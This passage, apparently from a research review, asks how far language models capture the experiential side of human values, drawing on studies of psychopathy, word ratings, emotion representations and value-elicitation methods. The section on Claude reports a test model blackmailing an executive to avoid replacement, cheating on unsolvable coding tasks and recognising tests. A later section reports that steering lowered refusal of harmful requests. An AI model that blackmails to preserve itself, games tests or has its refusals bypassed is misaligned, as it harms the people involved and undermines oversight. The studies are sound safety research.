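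Something similar could be true of values. A text-trained system might accurately represent how promises, excuses and blame are related and still be unreliable about details that people rarely mention because they can all feel them.

In *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind*, Striem-Amit, Wang and colleagues (2018) scanned the brains of 12 people born blind and 14 sighted people as they were presented with words for things blind people can't perceive, such as "rainbow" and "red", and related things they can, such as "rain" and "square". In the blind group, an upper part of the left anterior temporal lobe was more active for the things they couldn't perceive than for those they could. The sighted group showed no such difference there. The same region responded more to abstract words like "freedom" than to concrete words like "cup", so people born blind may process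 the concept of a rainbow partly as an abstract idea.

A different location in the brain doesn't mean a poorer understanding, and the experiment didn't measure understanding. The comparison with values is also limited because colours don't matter to people in the way that injuries do, and a person can know what red is without caring about it.

### People who feel little guilt or sympathy

Psychopathy is more relevant to the question because it involves reduced guilt and empathy. In a 1995 study, James Blair asked ten psychopathic inmates and ten others about two kinds of misbehaviour. Most people think a teacher's permission would make it fine to talk in class, which breaks a convention, but not to hit someone, which breaks a moral rule. The psychopathic inmates mostly did not draw this distinction, which looked like strong support for sentimentalism.

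But they failed in a surprising way, by treating the conventions as moral rules. Prisoners who hope to be released have a motive to condemn everything. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl removed this motive by telling 109 inmates how many of the acts were moral violations and asking them to pick these out. The inmates' overall psychopathy scores did not predict their accuracy, but some components of the scores did.

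The larger study is the better one, and it suggests that people can recognise moral wrongs about as well as others while feeling unusually little about them. A sentimentalist can still say that psychopathic people merely know which acts others condemn, and no sorting task could rule that out. But then the missing feeling has less to do with whether someone applies a moral concept correctly than with whether they care. Psychopathic people also still feel things such as anger and enjoyment, and they learned moral words while other people were praising and punishing them.

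Atiq argues in *Knowledge by Acquaintance & Impartial Virtue* that people who are indifferent to suffering lack a kind of knowledge. Bertrand Russell thought that seeing a colour or feeling a headache gives someone direct knowledge of it, "knowledge by acquaintance", which doesn't consist in believing truths. Atiq defines suffering as a conscious pain together with a felt aversion to it. Someone directly acquainted with another person's suffering would therefore be acquainted with the aversion too, and Atiq argues that they would have to be motivated to relieve the suffering.

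Atiq's account can accommodate torturers, who may know exactly how much something hurts, because they still aren't acquainted with the victim's aversion. Strictly speaking, nobody else is either, because people can't have each other's experiences. Atiq answers that empathic distress comes close, and that people who respond to it by helping, instead of looking away to spare themselves, show a kind of intellectual courage. A text-trained model wouldn't get acquaintance from any amount of text, because sentences convey only truths. But it would mainly lack a source of motivation, which developers already try to supply through training.

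### Two arguments about AI from 2026

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), Heylighen argues that language models have "acquired preferences" but no inherent values. Living things constantly rebuild themselves out of what they take in, and die if this stops. Evolution has therefore given them internal checks that act before natural selection does. An animal spits out a bitter berry, for example, before the poison can kill it. Pain is another such check. For Heylighen, having a feeling means experiencing a situation as good or bad for one's own life, and a language model, which just stops if its power fails, has no life for a prompt to help or threaten.

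Heylighen doubts that a robot body could substitute for feelings, because it lacks the network of hormones, tissues and organs that reacts to any threat to an organism's survival. A robot consists mostly of hard, inert material and needs little except a charged battery. Heylighen does accept that sensors and limbs could in principle solve Harnad's problem of connecting words to things.

The history of animals shows one way for values to arise, but it doesn't rule out others. Heylighen allows that something non-biological might have experiences one day. Part of the case also depends on how people currently use the models. Heylighen points out that a model's internal numbers stay fixed after training and it does nothing between prompts, so an "upset" leaves a trace only in the chat history. This is less true of an assistant that stores memories and works on a project for weeks.

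Heylighen nevertheless thinks models can apply human values quite well. They learn from text that people condemn killing the innocent, so when they continue a sentence about it, they will almost certainly condemn it too. On this account, a system needs feelings to have its own values but not to apply ours. Heylighen doesn't expect it to apply them perfectly, and thinks the real problem of alignment is that a model may harm people by accident while pursuing a user's goal. Relying on text seems safe enough when the subject is murder, which people discuss constantly. It is riskier in cases like Danziger's film clips, where something bad happens that nobody has put into words.

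In *Functional Emotion Without Character* (September 2026), Zare accepts the evidence that emotion concepts inside Claude affect its behaviour, but argues that this isn't character, by which Zare means a stable organisation of emotional dispositions. Zare thinks character also requires a body, or something like one, whose condition matters to the system's continued operation, a past that changes how the system responds, and a lasting model of itself that ties this past to its values.

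Zare's example for the first requirement is a battery. A model can ignore or contradict a sentence saying that the battery is low, but it can't ignore a flat battery. Shame shows why the other two requirements matter. A model can write a convincing apology, but it generally has no past of its own to be ashamed of and no future reputation to lose. Zare doesn't think a log of old conversations is enough unless those events change how the system evaluates new ones.

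Suppose two people each find a wallet and return it. One badly wanted the money and resisted, while the other was never tempted. Aristotle would call only the second virtuous, and the first may be more likely to give in next time. Zare applies this distinction to alignment, arguing that a model's approved answers are similarly weak evidence of what it will do when the incentives change or nobody is checking.

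Zare says the three requirements come from a conceptual analysis that may be incomplete. No experiment has tested whether systems that meet them behave more reliably. Meeting them wouldn't make a system good, since a character can be vicious and a system with something to lose may be dangerous. The requirements also concern having a virtue more than understanding one.

What Aristotle called practical wisdom involves both understanding and feeling, and it includes noticing what matters in a situation. Zare points out that two agents with identical dispositions can act differently because one has misread what is happening, for instance by taking a cruel joke for friendly teasing. Somebody also has to decide what the right response would have been. A belief can be checked against the facts, but Zare finds no equivalent check for an emotion, which can only be appropriate or inappropriate by a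 standard that people supply. Giving a machine feelings wouldn't supply that standard, since people have feelings and still disagree about what deserves anger.

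## How much of this structure models learn from text

People born unable to feel pain learn a good deal about it from words, and a language model has far more words to learn from. Researchers test how much models learn about human experience from text by giving models and people the same tasks and comparing their answers. The results depend heavily on the task.

### Comparing patterns of similarity

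The simplest way to compare a model with people is one dimension at a time. If both rate the same words for valence, the correlation between their ratings measures how well they agree. But this method ignores how the dimensions combine. Representational similarity analysis, which Fernandino and Conant used in their priming study, accounts for this by comparing pairs of words.

Suppose a person and two models rate three words from 1 to 9, first for valence and then for arousal (how exciting something is). The ratings are invented.

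| Word | Person | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cruelty | 2, 8 | 3, 6 | 5, 8 |
| courage | 8, 8 | 7, 6 | 5, 7 |
| fairness | 8, 5 | 7, 3 | 5, 3 |

Each word is a point on a plane, so we can measure the distance between any two. The person's ratings of "cruelty" and "fairness" differ by 6 in valence and 3 in arousal, which gives a distance of √(6² + 3²) ≈ 6.7.

| Pair | Person | Model A | Model B |
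|---|---|---|---|
| courage and fairness | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| cruelty and courage | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| cruelty and fairness | 6.7 | 5 | 5 |

The last step is to correlate the columns of distances, often by rank. Model A never gives the same rating as the person, but it puts the three pairs in the same order, so its rank correlation with the person is 1. Model B rates every word as neutral in valence. It therefore puts cruelty closest to courage, and its correlation with the person is only 0.5. (Three pairs are far too few for a real study, but 100 words give 4,950.)

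As with the cosine similarities earlier, reversing Model A's valences wouldn't change its score, so it is best to compare the separate dimensions as well.

### Rating senses and movements

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) used both methods in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro to rate about 4,442 words on 18 dimensions, then compared the answers with people's ratings. Eleven of the dimensions were the Lancaster norms' six senses and five kinds of movement. The other seven, which they call non-sensorimotor, include valence, arousal and how easy a word is to picture. When first asked about the senses, the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers instead asked how much human beings experience each word.

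GPT-4's valence ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with people's, and GPT-3.5's had a correlation of 0.90. In a stricter test, Xu and colleagues checked whether each model agreed with individual people as well as those people agreed with each other. They found no shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensorimotor dimensions (four models on seven dimensions each), 4 of 24 on the senses, and 2 of 20 on movement. The six sensory and movement comparisons without a shortfall were all GPT-4's.

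Representational similarity analysis gave similar results, with some differences between the companies' models. For the two GPT models, agreement with people was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the non-sensorimotor dimensions, but about 0.21 lower for movement. For the two Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both the senses and movement.

Interoception is probably the most important sense for value words. GPT-4 fell short of human agreement on interoception by about 0.1 standard deviations, while the other three models fell short by 1.8 to 4.1.

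Movement may have been hardest because people rarely describe it in writing. Readers don't need to be told, for example, that a character bent her elbow to drink. Another possible explanation is that understanding movement depends more on having a body. If the first explanation is right, enough text describing movement could close the gap.

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text. They improved most over the older models on dimensions that are closely related to sight in people's ratings, such as how easy a word is to picture. How closely a dimension is related to sight accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement between dimensions in the GPT models, compared with 26% in Google's. But GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in many ways besides training on images. GPT-4 also closed nearly all of GPT-3.5's gap on taste, which is almost unrelated to sight, so images probably aren't the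 whole explanation.

Developers have long since replaced these models, and newer ones do better on the senses. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 models rate 751 English nouns on 14 dimensions, including emotion, morality, colour and sound. The ratings from the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.87 between two groups of people. The six strongest models averaged between 0.84 and 0.89 on the five sensory dimensions, but ranged from 0.12 to 0.58 on the one movement dimension. The earlier finding about the senses seems largely out of date, while the one about movement has held up, though the two studies used different words and questions.

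The newer results also show that a model can rate sensory content well without training on images. Qwen3 8B, which learned from text alone, scored 0.81 on the sensory dimensions, while its image-trained counterpart scored 0.30. The two may differ in other parts of their training, so this doesn't show that training on images lowers the score.

### Listing what comes to mind

The same 21 models did much worse when the prompt didn't name the dimensions. Harpaintner and colleagues had asked people what came to mind for abstract nouns. Chlapanis and colleagues repeated that study with the models, using 293 of the German nouns in English translation. They asked each model for four properties, situations or associations per noun, and did this ten times to match the ten people who had seen each noun. Another language model then sorted the answers into the original four categories.

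The score measures how closely a model follows people in giving different kinds of answer to different nouns. Suppose 70% of people's answers for "panic" are inner states, but only 10% of their answers for "theory" are. A model scores well if its own share of inner states rises and falls with people's from noun to noun. The score is the average of this correlation across the four kinds of answer.

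Two groups of ten people would score an estimated 0.97 against each other. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.38. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.26.

The models listed too many verbal associations and too few inner states, as these percentages of all answers show:

| | Sensorimotor | Inner states and emotions | Social | Verbal associations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
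| People | 34 | 33 | 8 | 26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31 | 14 | 11 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 | 14 | 8 | 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35 | 8 | 9 | 48 |

Gemini gave sensorimotor answers about as often as people did, but for different nouns, and its correlation with people in that category was just 0.31. The models were much more like each other than like people, perhaps because they learned from overlapping collections of text.

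A second experiment used a different task, giving five clues to help a partner guess each of 235 abstract words. The best model scored 0.37, and people scored 0.92 against each other. Chlapanis and colleagues describe the gap as specific to abstract words, because the models did better on concrete ones. But the best model reached only 0.53 on concrete words, so part of the gap seems to come from how models do this kind of task in general.

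Some simpler explanations don't account for the result. Asking for twelve properties instead of four raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 0.35, but inner states still made up only about 17% of its answers. Two of three models improved a little, to 0.34 at most, when told to write the first things an ordinary person would think of. All three did worse when told to draw on moments when they had personally experienced the thing. The pooled answers of all 21 models scored only 0.39.

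Training a model to be an assistant may be part of the cause. In a test of two small models before and after this training, using the same prompt, the earlier versions scored 0.41 and 0.45 and the later ones 0.37 and 0.36. The earlier versions also listed more inner states, but still far too many verbal associations. They needed three worked examples to do the task at all, and examples can influence which kinds of answer a model gives.

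The ceiling of 0.97 is probably too high. It accounts for differences between the people who gave the answers, but apparently not for differences between the coders who sorted them. When two of the researchers sorted 2,077 of the models' answers by hand, they agreed on only 69%. Using their labels instead of the language model's barely changed the scores, but a new group of people with new coders might not reach 0.97 either. A fairer ceiling would be the score of people's original answers when sorted by the same language model. That ceiling would probably still be far above 0.38.

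### Knowing a dimension and using it

The models can evidently rate a word's connection to emotion when asked, but when free to mention anything, they mention emotion much less than people do. On the 93 nouns that appeared in both tasks, they reached 78% of the human ceiling when rating and 32% when listing. Representational similarity analysis gave an average of 0.49 for the ratings and 0.10 for the lists.

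For example, a model might give "betrayal" the highest possible rating for emotion, then list "treason", "Judas", "broken promise" and "trust", where a person might list "anger" and "feeling sick". The model has the information about emotion, but the listing task didn't lead it to use that information as a person would.

This could matter for value concepts because people rarely name the relevant dimension when they ask for help. A manager who wants a funny speech about a colleague's divorce doesn't first ask the model to rate how humiliating the speech would be. If the model takes inner states into account only when someone mentions them, it could write a speech that it would have rated as humiliating if asked.

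But a list of words is weak evidence of what a model would consider in a case like this. People's own ratings and lists also differ on how much interoception matters to abstract words. The instructions are ambiguous too, and a model trained to be informative may read "whatever comes to mind" as a request for useful facts about the word.

Chlapanis and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for the missing information among the features of two models, Gemma 3 4B and 12B. To find candidate features, they took 425 nouns strongly tied to one category, such as "surprise" for inner states, and wrote ten sentences ending in each noun. They removed the noun and recorded which features were active where it should have come next. They then gave the models property-listing prompts for the 751 rated nouns and checked whether each feature was more active for nouns that people had rated higher on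 a dimension.

For most dimensions, the best feature correlated with people's ratings at between 0.6 and 0.8. In some cases, this was higher than the correlation for ratings the same model gave when asked. Choosing the best of many features inflates the result somewhat, but chance alone wouldn't produce correlations this high over so many nouns. So information about emotion and the senses seems to be active inside the model while it lists properties, even though little of it appears in the list.

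Some features are narrower than the names of their dimensions suggest. One of the sensory features responds mainly to food, and one of the social features mainly to family relations. Strengthening the best feature for inner states raised the share of inner states in the smaller Gemma's answers by about 9 percentage points, and strengthening the best social feature raised the social share by about 15. This confirms that the features affect what the model lists, but strengthening them doesn't make the model choose the same nouns as people do.

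Larger models are better at rating but not at listing. Between Gemma's versions with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters, the sensory score rose from −0.09 to 0.70, while the listing score fell from 0.27 to 0.20, the lowest of all 21 models. Ratings of emotion and social content were already fairly good in the smallest models. The two Qwen models trained on images scored 0.02 and 0.10 lower on listing than their text-only counterparts. Developers have since released stronger models than any in this test, so the exact scores may be out of date, but nothing in these results suggests that size alone would close the gap.

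### Emotion concepts in Claude

The listing experiments asked models for emotional structure, but the study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, since succeeded by newer versions, is evidence that a model also uses this structure without being asked. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a direction in the model's activations for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they had the model write 1,200 short stories that conveyed the emotion without naming it, on 100 topics such as a neighbour's building work or a rejected manuscript. They averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral conversations.

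They then looked for the main ways the 171 directions differ. The largest accounts for 26% of the variation and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The next accounts for 15% and separates calm states from excited ones. For the 45 emotions that also appear in a study of people, positions on the first axis correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.81, and positions on the second correlated with ratings of arousal at 0.66.

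Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this very surprising, since much simpler methods might find the same pattern in the emotion words alone. The effects on behaviour are more interesting. In one test, Claude works as a company's email assistant. It learns from the emails that the company will replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 tried to blackmail the executive 22% of the time. A small push along the "desperate" direction raised this to 72%, and an equally small push along "calm" reduced it to zero. (The final version recognised the scenario as a test too often to be useful here.)

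Something similar happened with programming tasks that had no honest solution. The model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers suppressed the "desperate" direction, and about 70% when they strengthened it. In one example, it cheated while its written reasoning showed no sign of desperation. So emotional structure can affect what a model does without appearing in what it writes, and a test that only counts the emotions a model mentions could miss that effect.

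Valence and arousal alone don't explain these effects. Desperation and nervousness are both unpleasant and tense, but suppressing "desperate" made blackmail less common, while suppressing "nervous" made it more common and led the model to express fewer moral doubts. Pleasant emotions didn't always improve behaviour either. Strengthening "loving" made the model more likely to humour a user who believed that his paintings predicted disasters. A useful account of experience-like structure would therefore need finer distinctions than valence and arousal provide.

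None of this shows that Claude feels desperate. People have written many stories about desperate characters who cheat and threaten, and a model that learned this pattern could reproduce it with or without feeling. The directions represent whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, no matter whose it is, so the researchers also trained a probe to detect emotions that a speaker has but doesn't express. It worked well on most of their artificial dialogues. But the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little to do with emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of the dialogues.

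### A circle or a V

Two other studies from April 2026 found valence and arousal in smaller, openly available models. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied one Llama and two Qwen models in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*. They computed directions for 27 emotions from labelled comments, asked each model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal, and fitted two axes that recovered those ratings from the directions. On the resulting plane, the emotions formed a circle, as they do in a well-known psychological model, but it was quite rough. The standard deviation of their distances from the centre was between a quarter and just over a third of the average distance.

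In the Llama model, the fitted axes recovered its valence ratings with a correlation of 0.97 and its arousal ratings with a correlation of 0.87. But 27 points are easy to fit, so a better test is whether the axes work for other words. For 44,728 words that people had rated, the correlation was 0.71 for valence and only 0.23 for arousal. Sun and colleagues suggest that arousal depends more on context. "Surprise", for instance, could refer to a birthday party or a tax bill.

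*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, by Choi and Weber (2026), reports that the models' representations of emotion form a V shape, with neutral text at the point, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant emotions along the other. For each pair of emotions, they trained a classifier to distinguish the two using activations from Gemma 2 9B or Mistral 7B. They treated the classifier's accuracy as the distance between the two emotions and drew a map from these distances. The maps matched human ratings of valence and arousal better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32.

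Psychologists have proposed both shapes, and a V makes sense if strong feelings of either kind tend to be exciting. The two studies used different models and measures, so they don't settle which shape is right for language models. Choi and Weber also built their maps only from comments whose emotion the model identified correctly, fewer than one in five, so their results may describe unusually clear cases. Much of the variation was spread over many other dimensions, which fits the finding that desperation and nervousness have different effects.

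Sun and colleagues also suggest a less psychological explanation for why pushing a model along these axes changes its behaviour. Increasing arousal cut the refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 87% to 5%. They argue that words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "can't", lie in a different part of the plane from words like "sure". Pushing the model towards one part makes the words there more likely, and the rest of the answer follows from how it starts. This seems plausible for refusals, which often depend on the first word or two, but less so for blackmail, which requires several steps of planning.

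### Whether prediction is enough

The strongest case that prediction is enough comes from another team, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They gave models descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and had them supply the word. After seeing 24 examples, Llama 3 70B gave exactly the right word for 89% of a large set of everyday objects. They used the model's activations just before it answered as its representation of the object.

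The pattern of similarities between objects hardly depended on which examples the model had seen. The pattern after 24 examples correlated at 0.97 with the pattern after 120. Across 67 models, those with patterns more like Llama's tended to do better on other tests of language and reasoning, so capable models seem to converge on a similar pattern.

This arrangement is also fairly similar to people's. The model's similarity scores correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of word pairs, compared with 0.46 for an older text-based method. When people picked the odd one out of three pictures, the model's scores predicted their choice 52% of the time, compared with 43% for the older method and 33% for guessing. Xu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that human-like concepts can arise from predicting text without contact with the world, because what matters is how concepts relate to each other.

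This is compatible with the listing results, because a model can arrange concepts internally much as people do and still write unusual lists. The tests also covered different kinds of concept. People describe many properties of objects such as chairs and dogs in text, but much of what separates teasing from cruelty depends on how the victim feels, which victims often keep to themselves. Someone who thinks that a concept is its place among other concepts can find the result encouraging for value concepts too, but the study did not test those.

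Training on human preferences can also distort evaluations. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) examined ten reward models, systems trained to predict which answers people prefer. They asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer, about 256,000 tokens for some models.

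The highest-scoring answers for one small model included "love", "wonder", "hope" and "bliss", and the lowest included "murdering", "massacres" and "Hitler". These results look sensible, but "pathologist" was also near the bottom, with almost the same score as "killers", perhaps because the word so often appears near descriptions of corpses. A person who considered what pathologists do would presumably not put them so close to killers.

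Similarly trained reward models also differed widely, even when they came from the same developer. They tended to overrate common words and systematically gave low scores to mentions of some groups, such as "Black people" and "Jews". Christian and colleagues suspect that the low scores are a side effect of training models to be harmless. If hateful text often mentions a group, a model can learn to penalise the group's name along with the hatred.

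Such errors may have causes other than a lack of experience. A reward model learns from whole replies, so a one-word answer is unusual input, and people who have bodies and feelings also come to dislike things by association. The errors still matter, because a reward model helps determine what an assistant learns to value. If it treats the name of a persecuted group as bad in itself, the assistant may learn to avoid the subject, even when a member of the group asks for help.

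## Building value representations from human data

A reward model learns only which whole answers people prefer, so its training doesn't distinguish their dislike of massacres from any dislike of the word "pathologist". People can give much more specific information by rating single words, describing what mattered to them in a hard decision, or having their brains scanned while they read about someone else's decision.

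### Predicting ratings from activations

The simplest method leaves the language model as it is. Researchers take words that people have already rated, for instance on how much each involves sensations inside the body, and record the model's activations for each word. They then look for weights that turn activations into ratings. For a word with activations h₁, h₂ and so on, the predicted rating is

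w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b.

A common version, ridge regression, chooses the weights and the constant b to minimise

sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + λ × (w₁² + w₂² + …).

The second term penalises large weights. A model may have thousands of activations per word while people have rated only a thousand or so words, so without a penalty the regression could match every known rating and still predict ratings for new words badly.

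As an invented example, suppose each word has just one activation and λ is 2. "Brick" has an activation of −2 and a rating of 0, "argument" has an activation of 0 and a rating of 1, and "panic" has an activation of 2 and a rating of 5. Because the activations average zero, b is the average rating, which is 2. The weight is the sum of each activation times its rating (10), divided by the sum of the squared activations plus λ (8 + 2), so it is 1. If "cruelty" is unrated and has an activation of 1, its predicted rating is 1 × 1 + 2 = 3.

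Such maps work fairly well. *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (2026) used ridge regression to predict ratings of German words, such as the age at which people learn them. When each word was represented by a list of numbers learned from both text and people's word associations, the regression explained an average of 72% of the variation in ratings not used to fit it. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) applied the same method to eleven sensory and motor dimensions, predicting the ratings for each tenth of 2,859 concepts with a regression fitted to the other nine tenths.

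The map produces an experiential profile for any word the model can represent, including words nobody has rated. But it only reads the model and doesn't change it. If researchers changed the rating of "panic" to 0 and fitted the map again, its predictions would change but the model's text would not. As with any probe, a good fit shows only that the information is present. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that probes can recover information even from randomised embeddings.

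A flexible map can also make a model look more human than it is. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) compared networks' patterns of similarity between pictures before and after fitting a linear map to people's odd-one-out choices. The correlations between different networks' patterns were typically between 0.2 and 0.5 before fitting, and the networks were much more alike afterwards. So a model's close match to people after fitting may come largely from the human data used to fit the map.

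### Making predictions pass through named concepts

A developer can instead build the concepts into the model, so that its predictions have to go through them. Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, did this with Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters that fills in masked words several at a time. Just before the step that scores possible tokens, a concept layer rewrites the activation h as a sum:

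h = k̂ + û + ε.

The first part, k̂, comes from named concepts. Each has a strength between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from h, and its own list of numbers, which works like a token's embedding. Multiplying each list by its strength and adding up the results gives k̂. The second part, û, is the same kind of sum over unnamed concepts that the model finds for itself. The remainder, ε, is whatever both sums miss. Since the final step only multiplies and adds, the score of a token y splits up in the same way:

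score of y = k̂·W + û·W + ε·W,

where W is the list of numbers the model uses to score y, and the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up.

In a hypothetical story, a boy reads his sister's diary aloud on the school bus, and the model scores "cruel" as the next word. The concept "humiliation" would add 2 to the score at full strength, but its strength here is 0.9, so it adds 1.8. "Bodily pain" would add 3 at full strength, but its strength is 0.1, so it adds 0.3. The unnamed concepts add 0.6 and the remainder adds 0.3, for a total of 3.0. Removing "humiliation" from the layer lowers the score by exactly 1.8, whereas removing a rating from a regression map would not change the model.

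Steerling has over 33,000 named concepts. To find them, Madsen and colleagues had a language model tag 44 million short passages by features such as topic, purpose and tone, then grouped the tags. They trained another model to label the rest of the training text. They then trained Steerling to predict words, detect the labelled concepts, keep the remainder small, and avoid repeating the named concepts' information in the unnamed ones. Its average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

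The concepts also affect what the model writes. Adding a concept's direction raised the concept's presence in the text from 0.03 to 1.07 on a scale from 0 to 2, but made the text somewhat less fluent. Further training, which included practice at responding to such changes, raised the concept's presence to 1.25.

None of this ties the concepts to experience, because a language model assigns the labels by reading text. But a developer could use experience-linked components as some of the named concepts. People would rate a sample of passages for components such as bodily pain, fear and being left out, and an annotator trained on those ratings would rate the rest. The concept strengths already run from 0 to 1, so they could be trained to match rescaled ratings. A few dozen such components would be little help in predicting text about tax law, though, so the model would have to rely mostly on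 unnamed concepts. Steerling already has three unnamed concepts for every named one, and Madsen and colleagues kept the remainder because dropping it made the model noticeably less capable.

This lets information easily bypass the named concepts. In the final model, an average of 88% of the size of a token's score came through the concept layer, but that figure counts named and unnamed concepts together. In the diary example it would be 90%, although the named concepts supply only 70%. A model could therefore do very well on this measure while its experiential components contributed almost nothing.

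Information that the label doesn't mention can also leak into a named concept. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The concept's strength would still correctly predict the effect of changing it, but the label would be misleading. Similarly, "bodily pain" might come to encode that the passage is from a war novel, if that helped to predict the next word. To prevent this, Madsen and colleagues often used the true labels during training in place of the model's predictions. True labels aren't available when the model is in use, so they phased them out in the last stage of training, which may have let some of the leakage return.

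### Asking people what they attend to

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) starts with people's choices rather than with ratings or labels, which both treat a value word as if it meant the same thing to everyone. It defines a value by what someone pays attention to when making a choice, leaving out anything that is only a means to an end. A person picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion expresses a value.

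A chatbot running on GPT-4 interviews people and writes each of them a value card listing what they attend to. Three people who all say they value honesty can get quite different cards. One lists the limits of the evidence for a claim, and another lists ways a listener might misunderstand. The third, "Embodied Authenticity", includes interoception in the value itself, listing sensations of openness or constriction in the body and a sense of settledness when words and actions match.

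One complete interview shows how a card comes about. The chatbot asked how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and the participant replied that abortion was murder. Asked about a decision of their own, the participant remembered thinking they were pregnant at college. They had been scared and worried, and would have had an abortion. Since then they had learned to think about how others would feel and to look to the Bible for guidance. GPT-4 turned this into a card called "Religious Adherence", which tells ChatGPT to attend to:

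- times when the user's religious beliefs guide a decision
- feelings of loyalty and blessing from following religious principles
- actions that fit the user's beliefs
- what happens if the user goes against them

The participant approved the card for use with fellow Christians only.

The card is more useful to a model than the slogan was. It suggests asking the girl what her faith means for her decision, and a reader could check whether an answer did so. But the card omits the fear and worry, which were the most vivid part of the account, and adds loyalty and blessing, which the participant never mentioned. A card closer to the interview might have included "moments when fear makes it hard to think about anyone else".

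Klingefjord and colleagues then connect the cards in a moral graph. GPT-4 writes a story about someone who used to live by one value and now lives by another, and participants say whether the person became wiser. If most say yes, the graph gets an arrow from the first value's card to the second's for that kind of situation. For example, participants thought that when motivation is the problem, someone who moves from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity" has become wiser.

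To find the wisest card for a situation, the researchers use PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, the votes for A also count toward D. In a trial, 500 Americans produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. "Informed Autonomy", the most common value among participants who had considered or had an abortion, rose to the top as more people took part. It slipped slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes.

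The stories are a serious weakness, because GPT-4 writes each one to make the change sound like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They also left training a model on the graph for later. In their demonstration, GPT-4 read the relevant cards before answering. A card about constriction in the chest is therefore just more text in the model's input, and how much it helps depends on what the model had already learned about such sensations.

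Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, place the moral graph in a wider family they call thick models of value, a name adapted from "thick concepts". They object to representing values as bare preferences, because a preference for career over relationships looks the same whether it comes from ambition or social pressure. They also object to representing values as unstructured text. An instruction to "be helpful" doesn't settle what to do when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam.

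A thick model adds structure without deciding which values people should have. It might restrict what counts as a value, as the cards do by excluding things that matter only as a means to something else. It might accept a norm only if a community lives by it, or a value only if it stays useful across many people and situations. It might also require each new value to improve on an old one, for instance by explaining when honesty should give way to tact.

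These requirements are compatible with grounding in experience, but a model could meet them without it. A thick model could represent fairness entirely through reasons and social practices. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. A language model also may not need all this structure from outside. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that a vague word such as "wise", interpreted through what the model already knows, could work. They object that nobody could then inspect the model's values or ensure they were the best available.

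### Sorting texts by moral theory

Values can also have a detailed structure with no experiential parts. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) builds an embedding space called HIVES from four theories: Moral Foundations Theory, Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, a theory of duties, and a theory of rights. Each theory is a tree whose broad categories branch into narrower ones. Seven language models vote on where a text belongs at each level, and people decide the unresolved cases.

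Training then pulls together texts that share a branch and take the same side, for or against the value, and pushes other texts apart. The theories are linked by 274 shared reference points, so a text about fairness in one theory can lie near a text about equal rights in another. Distinguishing texts that support a value from texts that oppose it avoids the problem with the experiential profiles, which placed cruelty close to courage.

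Similarities in HIVES matched the theories' trees over 20% better than those in two other embedding models. This shows that HIVES learned the trees, but not whether the theories divide up morality well.

HIVES should place the sentence "He left the dog tied up in the sun all day" on the opposing side of care. An experiential decomposition would rate the heat, the thirst and perhaps the dog's distress, and those ratings would change if the man had left the dog in the shade. Kim and colleagues do measure degree, by having language models rank texts from most supportive of a value to most opposed and converting the rankings to scores. This is more stable than asking for scores directly. The models gave the same text scores with opposite signs 29% of the time with rankings and 48% of the time with direct scores. But they still judge how bad the act is overall, without separating out what makes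 it bad.

The theories have an advantage in cases where experience provides little guidance. Breaking a promise to someone who has died causes no pain and may never upset anyone, but a list of duties would naturally cover it.

### Tuning on ratings, similarities and brain scans

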